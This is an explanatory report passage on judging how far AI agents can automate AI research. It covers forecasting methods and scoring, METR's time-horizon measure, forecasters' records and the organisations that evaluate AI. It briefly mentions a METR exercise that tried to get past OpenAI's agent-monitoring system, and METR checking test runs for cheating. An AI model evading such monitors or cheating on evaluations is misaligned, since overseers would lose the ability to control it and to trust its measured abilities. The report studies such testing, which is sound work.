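The invention test measures improvement on a fixed score, relative to one successful human idea. The rejected papers test whether an agent can take a whole project from question to convincing answer. Anthropic's estimate measures how people and AI divide the work inside one company. Because these are different quantities, an average of 15%, 2% and 26% would be meaningless.

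All three could easily be true of the same model. Suppose 26 of a lab's 100 pieces of work consist of watching training runs, fixing broken code and preparing data. An agent could lead all 26 under supervision without ever having an original idea worth publishing.

OpenAI's records suggest that agents' success varies with the length and type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya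 completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

Infobae also reports that researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that their own idea only began to work after the agent suggested a change. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that AI contributed more to the ideas behind the later model, which matters for this question.

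### Comparing the hypotheses

Most views of such agents fit one of three hypotheses. An *independent researcher* could get from an open question to a publishable answer by itself. A *capable engineer* could do much of the technical work alone but would need a person to choose directions and judge results. An *assistant* would need a person closely involved in any substantial task.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also belongs in the grid. After eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

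| Evidence | Independent researcher | Capable engineer | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 2% of SDPO's gain | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Experts rejected both papers | Against | Fits | Fits |
| The agent did the engineering in both projects | Fits | Fits | Strongly against |
| Claude led 26% of the work, none of it fully alone | Weakly against | Fits | Against |
| OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Weakly against | Fits | Against |
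| Anthropic's progress roughly doubled | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Like the fever in Heuer's example, the last row doesn't help answer this question, because AI could double a company's pace purely by assisting people. It may still be the most important finding in the table for anyone worried about the pace of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that much of the acceleration did come from assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

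METR's estimate also shows how a single interval can understate uncertainty by covering chance variation within one method but not the choice of method. On Anthropic's own index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included.

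In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because an individual's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. The other evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, accepting that this makes the work harder to verify. He argued that the details could help others go faster.

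"Capable engineer" is the only hypothesis with no evidence against it. Without the row on engineering in the two research projects, the only evidence against "assistant" would be the companies' own figures. The evidence against "independent researcher" is stronger because it comes from two outside groups using different methods.

### From the grid to a probability

A grid can rank hypotheses but doesn't give a probability. The two rejected papers are the closest match to the question, so they are a reasonable place to start. Suppose that before seeing any results, every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible. After *n* rejections and no acceptances, the chance that the true rate is at least *r* is

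(1 − r)<sup>n + 1</sup>

After two rejections, the chance that the agent's true acceptance rate is at least one half is 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%. But leading conferences accept only roughly a quarter of submissions, so an agent with that acceptance rate would be doing about as well as the average human submitter. The chance that the true rate is at least a quarter is 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42%. Two rejections are therefore poor evidence that agents are worse than the people who usually submit papers.

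Other facts lower the estimate. The scores of 2 and 1 were well below the pass mark, both projects had similar problems, and the invention test found weaknesses too. The main reason to raise it is that none of the tests of whole papers used a model as new as GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains on related tasks, and the next section covers such trends. It is hard to say which side is stronger, so the estimate moves only slightly, to about 15%.

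This judgement assumes that the newest models haven't suddenly become much better at choosing research directions and knowing when to abandon them, and that the two research questions were typical. If most progress in AI comes from improving well-defined scores, as Kirgis and colleagues admit it might, agents could greatly speed up the field without passing this test.

The finished judgement could read as follows:

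> AI agents can do much of the engineering in AI research unaided, but people still choose most of the directions and judge the results. As of early December 2026, it is very unlikely (about 15%) that the best public agent, working alone for six days on open machine-learning questions, could write papers that experts would accept at a leading conference at least half the time. Confidence in this estimate is low because it rests mainly on two graded papers and one invention test, all using models that newer ones have surpassed. It also assumes that the newer models are only gradual improvements. The estimate would rise to about 50% if three of the next four graded attempts were accepted, or if several labs credibly reported that agents had come up with the main ideas behind a new model.

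The figure of three in four comes from the same arithmetic. Three acceptances and one rejection, added to the two earlier rejections, would make the true rate equally likely to be above or below one half. If the new attempts all used a much better model, they should count for more than the old ones, and the estimate for that model would be higher.

Someone else could reasonably put the estimate at 5% or 30%. Writing out the steps lets them see which one they disagree with.

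### Whether the tradecraft works

Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses have had disappointing results. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues asked people to analyse the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, giving them the evidence in stages. The technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants without professional experience in intelligence analysis.

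In a study published in 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use the technique or not on a problem where the correct probabilities were known. Those trained in it didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith found no significant effect on confirmation bias in another experiment published that year.

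These studies used small groups and short, artificial problems, whereas analysts normally work on a question for longer and with colleagues. The studies could have missed a small benefit. But the burden of proof is on the technique's supporters, and after more than twenty years of use they have little evidence that it works.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock offered an explanation in 2018 that applies to structured analytic techniques in general. Most of these techniques treat biases as running in only one direction, although most biases have an opposite, so an analyst who tries hard to avoid overconfidence may end up underconfident. The techniques also break a judgement into many small ones, each of which adds some random error, and nobody checks whether the errors cancel.

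Both criticisms apply to the procedure above. Someone who has just read about old models and poor elicitation may assume that every flaw makes AI look weaker than it is, and so overrate it. Someone who has just read about leaked tests may make the opposite mistake. Two people filling in the grid may also disagree about whether a 26% share counts "against" the assistant hypothesis or only "weakly against" it. The grid is therefore more useful as a record of reasoning that others can dispute than as a way to calculate the answer.

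Combining several people's judgements has better evidence behind it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported in 2018 that intelligence analysts who used Heuer's technique were no more accurate than those who didn't. Two simple statistical steps improved accuracy much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% across the alternatives, and they averaged the probabilities of different analysts. For the AI research question, combining judgements would mean asking perhaps five people to read the same evidence and each write down a probability before they discuss it.

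The directive's scale also loses precision. Friedman and colleagues studied several hundred thousand geopolitical forecasts in 2018 and found that the forecasts became less accurate when their numerical probabilities were rounded into broad verbal categories, including those that American analysts use. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, which is a large difference to anyone preparing for a disaster. Writing the number next to the words avoids this loss.

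It is also hard to tell whether a piece of analysis meets the standards. *the odni rating scale issues abound* (2019), a post on the philosopher Tim van Gelder's website, questions whether ODNI's method of rating reports against the directive is reliable, valid or efficient. Marcoci and colleagues tested a similar method that year by having 15 people rate 64 reports with a rubric based on the directive. The reliability of individual ratings was poor even after training, but that of averaged ratings was good to excellent, so they recommended using at least three raters. A group that reviewed AI papers against a checklist would probably need several reviewers per paper for the same reason, which would multiply its costs.

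A report can satisfy every standard and still be wrong. In a paper for RAND, Stebbins and colleagues propose adding forecasting methods to the existing techniques. For example, an analyst might use scenario planning to imagine how events could unfold, then turn each scenario into a precise question with a probability and a date. This would fix a weakness in the judgement about AI research, which gives a probability but no date for checking it.

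## Forecasting AI progress and scoring the forecasts

The judgement about AI research in the previous section included a probability but, unlike a forecast, no date on which anyone could check it. Once a forecast's date passes, the forecaster gets a score, and enough scores show how far to trust that person's next probability.

### Making a forecast

1. Write a question that two people who disagree would settle in the same way.
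2. Start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened) or from a trend.
3. Adjust for whatever makes this case different.
4. Record a probability, with the date and the reasons.
5. Update it when new evidence arrives, and keep the old figures.
6. Score every recorded forecast, including the embarrassing ones.

A forecasting question should name the source, threshold and deadline that will settle it. For example, "Will METR have published, by 30 November 2027, a time horizon of at least 100 hours for a publicly available model?" does this. It also needs a rule for what happens if METR publishes nothing, which here will count as a "no". "Will AI be able to do software engineering by 2028?" is a worse question because people could still argue about the answer in 2029.

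### Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (1 − 0.1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81, and one who gave it 40% scores (1 − 0.4)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36, which is much better, although both thought the event unlikely. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

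The rule rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

(p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It treats confident mistakes much more harshly. These are the scores for an event that happened:

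| Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, which is a serious weakness for questions about rare disasters. The logarithmic score does distinguish them, but its penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score, which later forecasts cannot offset.

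### Calibration and correlated questions

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

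It takes a lot of questions to find out whether someone is calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen.

Questions about AI are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, scores in maths, science and coding rose together, so anyone who had expected fast progress was right about all three at once. If the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

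n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are worth about two. A forecaster who did brilliantly on all 20 may have been right about a single thing, and could be wrong about the next one. A record that covers several years and different kinds of question, such as revenue, regulation and benchmark scores, is much better evidence. Comparisons between forecasters should also use the same questions, since some people pick easy ones.

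### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is probably the best-known trend in AI forecasting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR estimates the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks suspicious runs for cheating.

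METR then fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time *t*, a curve of this kind gives the agent's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when *t*, the task's length, equals *h*. METR first put GPT-5's *h* at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of only 25 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

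A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an AI works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to the time a skilled newcomer would need, and someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker.

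### Error in the measurement

The error in these figures is large. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January update that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The update raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed, and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the others.

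The new tasks also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, or roughly six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The best models could do almost all of the tasks, so the results gave little idea of where those models would start to fail. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and harder tasks in November, and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

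METR says in the same update that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and cost is part of the reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would outgrow tasks of that length within months.

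Much of the work that matters can't be scored automatically, so METR added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on human judges, who are slow and can disagree, so METR can't simply add the results to the curve.

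### What critics say about the horizon

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measure about whether AI will replace workers. Its tasks seldom involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and the people METR timed were a small and biased sample of its peers.

These are good reasons to distrust the 27 hours as a description of ordinary work, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If METR's people were twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, the true horizon would be half as long, but it would double just as often. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, which is possible because METR has had to estimate most of the longest times.

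In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the horizon with records of real work. Naam estimates that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates based on the METR trend were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October.

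The gap is real, but its size depends on the success rate. The previous section's 46% figure for OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on that work. That is about a twelfth of 27 hours, partly because METR used newcomers' times.

The speed of improvement at that level also looks different. Assuming a METR-style curve, the rise in OpenAI's success rates between March and October (see the previous section) implies that the horizon doubled about twice in seven months, close to METR's rate. That calculation uses only four success rates, and researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to AI. But the figures suggest that AI is improving quickly at completing longer tasks some of the time, and more slowly at completing short tasks reliably. The slower trend matters more to an employer who can't check the work.

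### A forecast from the trend

If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

h × 2<sup>m/d</sup>

Starting from 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 27 × 2<sup>12/3.6</sup>, or about 270 hours, in November 2027, which is nearly seven 40-hour weeks of human work. A doubling time of seven months gives about 90 hours. After two years, the two doubling times would give roughly 2,700 and 290 hours, about a ninefold difference.

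Over a year or more, the doubling time therefore matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon today is half of METR's figure, a forecaster who uses that figure and assumes the fast trend will predict each later horizon one doubling time, or 3.6 months, too early. Over one year, the choice between the fast and slow trends changes the forecast about as much as a threefold error in the starting point.

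The answer to the 100-hour question is "yes" if the horizon doubles at least every 6.4 months or so. Every recent estimate of the doubling time is shorter than that, and the average since 2019 is almost exactly equal to it. Growth could slow if companies hold back their models or run short of chips, and it could speed up as AI does more of the research. An 85% chance that the best public model passes 100 hours seems reasonable.

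METR also has to measure and publish the result. Its tasks became too easy in the spring, and it took until November to replace them, so it may not have tasks long enough to support a figure of 100 hours by the deadline. With a 75% chance that it does, the forecast is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%. The measurement is more uncertain than the AI's progress. A forecaster who cares about AI progress should write a second question that doesn't depend on METR, perhaps whether maintainers of large software projects will merge changes of a certain size that agents wrote alone.

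If METR published a time horizon of 60 hours in March 2027, the forecaster should raise the probability, because the horizon would have doubled more than once in four months and would need less than one more doubling to reach the threshold. If METR announced that it was abandoning the measure, the probability should fall almost to zero, even though AI itself would not have changed.

### Who was too slow

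Many forecasts about AI have been too slow, especially about mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a top score of 12.7% by mid-2022 and about 52% by 2025. The top score in mid-2022 was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated how well image classifiers would handle images altered to fool them, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

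The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, biology and nuclear war. In 2025 the institute checked the questions whose dates had passed. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

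The Brier scores for those two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, which are both terrible. The logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, separate them more clearly. The experts also did better on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. They gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred, whereas the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions the institute could settle, which also covered other subjects. Both were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they weren't underestimating new technology in general.

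Another of the institute's studies from 2025 asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030. When researchers ran the test, a model that was already available matched the team. The forecasters had misjudged what existing models could do, an error they could have avoided by testing one.

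Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys several hundred experts. In early results, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, so in 2026 most of the forecasts could not yet be scored. The panel will become more useful as the questions resolve, because it will show which experts changed their minds early and in the right direction.

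The most recent case of forecasters expecting too little progress concerns AI's effect on AI research. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR estimated that it was about twice as fast.

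### Who was too fast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In August, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85% by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%. Six months later, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was still only 80.9%. Because of faulty tasks, the highest score a model can fairly reach is probably about 84%, so the forecast may have been too high for any model to meet fairly.

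Another commenter thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the scenario's fastest curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year. None seems to have done so, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. The scenario was too fast by a few months, and its critics had good reason to expect a longer delay.

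AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected public predictions for the end of 2025. The typical forecast was close on benchmark scores overall but far too low on AI companies' revenue.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January. Cotra's median for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within two months METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But that estimate had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median. Although the November tasks are different and the year isn't quite over, the forecast has so far been more accurate on this measure than Cotra's criticism suggested.

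### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, and has moved its dates both earlier and later. The dates are for two milestones. The first is an *Automated Coder*, which exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, which is harder to reach, is a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

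| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario has AI taking over coding in 2027 |
| About January 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again, with Kokotajlo at 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

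*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported the change in April. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods because relying on METR's horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated from that report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In the update, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

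Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. A forecaster who takes in evidence as it arrives will make many changes, but other people shouldn't be able to predict their direction. There is also a limit on how much a good forecaster should move. For a yes-or-no question that starts at probability *p*, the squared changes up to the final answer should add up, on average, to

p(1 − p)

If a forecaster updates correctly on a yes-or-no question, the squared changes in their probability, including the final move to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, then to 60%, 30% and 70%, has already reached 0.50 with the question still open. One such case could be bad luck, but if it happens on many questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

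That calculation needs probabilities for one fixed question, so it can't be done with the AI Futures Project's published medians. The reversals at least rule out a steady drift in one direction. The November change is a better test, and it looks more like the result of a weak model than of ordinary updating. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it weren't. Someone who believed the 4% would then raise it to about 18% after seeing the report. Lifland and colleagues instead largely accepted METR's figure and concluded that their model had been wrong. That may be right, but they also say that they couldn't firmly establish why it was wrong.

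One of their new forecasts still uses that model. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The model had treated those futures as very unlikely, so they depend on its most extreme settings. When they also required a slower speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't need the model, mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These extrapolations deserve more weight, although several rely on what Anthropic has reported about itself and so aren't independent of one another.

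The evidence behind the change is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed much of it from the published report. METR considered a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. Infobae reports METR's warning that its index uses easily checked tasks and could overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people raising the alarm belong to a small circle, and that many of their premises are still strongly disputed. Several of them changed their forecasts after reading the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

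Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that many of them are making up for earlier failures to update, since the companies had been saying much the same. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. If forecasters could have guessed that METR would confirm this estimate, they should have updated sooner. But it is also reasonable to wait for an outside check on a company's claims about itself, although the forecasters who waited then had to make a larger update.

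### Objections to forecasting AI

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere listed obstacles to using forecasting to understand AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that took months to settle, so their skill may not carry over to questions about 2050 or 2100. Questions with clear-cut answers often leave out what people care about, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. It is also hard to reward accurate long-term forecasts. At 4% interest, a dollar that a prediction market pays out in 2050 is worth about 39 cents today, and nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out.

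The usual reply to the problem of long-range questions is to score people on short ones and give more weight to the long-range views of those who did well. The tournament's results offer little support for this. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the questions it had settled and how much risk people saw by 2100. Short-term scores are still useful for short-term forecasts, which are often what a ministry or company needs. Another method is to look for early signs on which rival views of the future disagree, so that events in the next year or two count for one side. (A later section covers studies in which sceptics and worried experts searched for such signs together.)

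Writing several questions about the same thing helps protect against bad wording in any one of them. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do research could ask about accepted papers, independently graded projects and the share of experiments that run without human help. If all three had the same answer, a flaw in one question would matter less. This takes more work, and because the questions are related, they aren't three independent tests of the forecaster.

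Benchmarks also disappear. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores for the AIs of 2035 on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests don't exist yet. People writing a long-term question can name a successor benchmark in advance or appoint a judge to choose one. They can also use a scale that combines many tests, such as the time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the changes in January showed how much new tasks can move the results.

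Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. People need such a unit to say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a bigger leap than another. For example, doubling a time horizon from one minute to two may be a very different achievement from doubling it from one week to two.

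This is a strong objection to treating the shape of the METR curve as the shape of AI progress. It matters less when forecasting whether a published figure will pass 100 hours, because we can settle that question without knowing how much better a 100-hour model is than a 50-hour one. Using the trend to estimate the probability only requires that the trend continue, whatever its units mean.

Fast progress also shortens the wait for feedback on forecasts. In 2022 the median superforecaster in the tournament expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. An AI did so in 2025, which showed that both forecasts were wrong.

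## Who should do the assessing, and how opposing experts can test their disagreement

Sastry proposed that a single centre do five jobs. Several organisations now do parts of that work, with different funders and different access to the AI companies.

### Who does the work now

METR most closely resembles the centre Sastry described. Besides measuring time horizons, it tests models before release and reviews the risk reports companies write about themselves. Its *Updates* page also lists a three-week attempt to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The attempt exposed several new weaknesses.

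METR is funded by donations, some of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free access to models from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

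Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, and read the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR is also fairly open about its uncertainty. METR researcher David Rein wrote of its time-horizon measurements, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

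Epoch AI runs benchmarks and publishes data on AI, including the Epoch Capabilities Index with its 90% intervals. Its *Funders* page lists about $50.1 million in large donations since 2022, including some $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Sastry is also on the list, with $100,000 for robotics research. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies it evaluates, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI stocks. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners.

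The Forecasting Research Institute has no special access to AI companies. It asks experts and superforecasters for probabilities, and it publishes anonymised data and code so that outsiders can check its results.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Under their earlier names, the two tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK institute also wrote Inspect, free software that other evaluators use. In December 2025, it published a report on trends across the models it had tested. CAISI publishes guidance and evaluations of particular models, including Chinese ones.

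The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research and includes no new tests. About a hundred experts contribute, and around 30 governments nominate advisers. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

| Sastry's activity | Who does some of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting services and training | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Futures Project | A regular service for ministries, hospitals and schools |
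| Bottom-line reports on a system | METR, Epoch AI, the two government institutes | Short reports on ordinary uses, with a likelihood and a confidence level |
| Adversarial collaborations | Forecasting Research Institute, in 2023 | Joint tests of disputed abilities |
| Pointing out faults in academic evaluations | Epoch AI, companies, individual researchers | Anyone whose regular job it is |
| Analytic tradecraft | METR, the International AI Safety Report | Shared standards, and evidence that they help |

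The fourth row is the largest gap. Coding benchmarks get many audits because companies compete on them, but nobody routinely checks new papers on AI in medicine, law or teaching. Funders' priorities probably explain part of this. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals for new benchmarks, it wanted tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as hacking or automated AI research, so a proposal to check misleading papers about hospital chatbots would not qualify.

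### Are evaluations good enough to base policy on?

That call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, closed in April 2025. It argued that evaluations weren't on track to fill the role that policy was giving them. Many safety plans rely on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to act, for example by pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. These commitments work only if tests can accurately measure that ability.

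Coefficient Giving saw three problems. First, most tests could rule out a danger but couldn't confirm one. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably can't attack a power grid, but passing the test doesn't show that it can. Once models pass all the easy tests, the results provide little evidence either way. Second, evaluators could measure a model's current abilities but couldn't predict the gains that would later come from better prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolds. In one study it cites, fine-tuning raised GPT-4's score by 26 points. Third, outside evaluators had too little time and access, and tighter security would make access harder still. Relying on the companies' own tests wouldn't solve this, because companies have an incentive to play down risks.

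Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

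METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR later put the plausible range of the speed-up at a factor of 1.3 to 3. With measurements that rough, a rule that depends on whether the factor is above or below two will often give the wrong answer.

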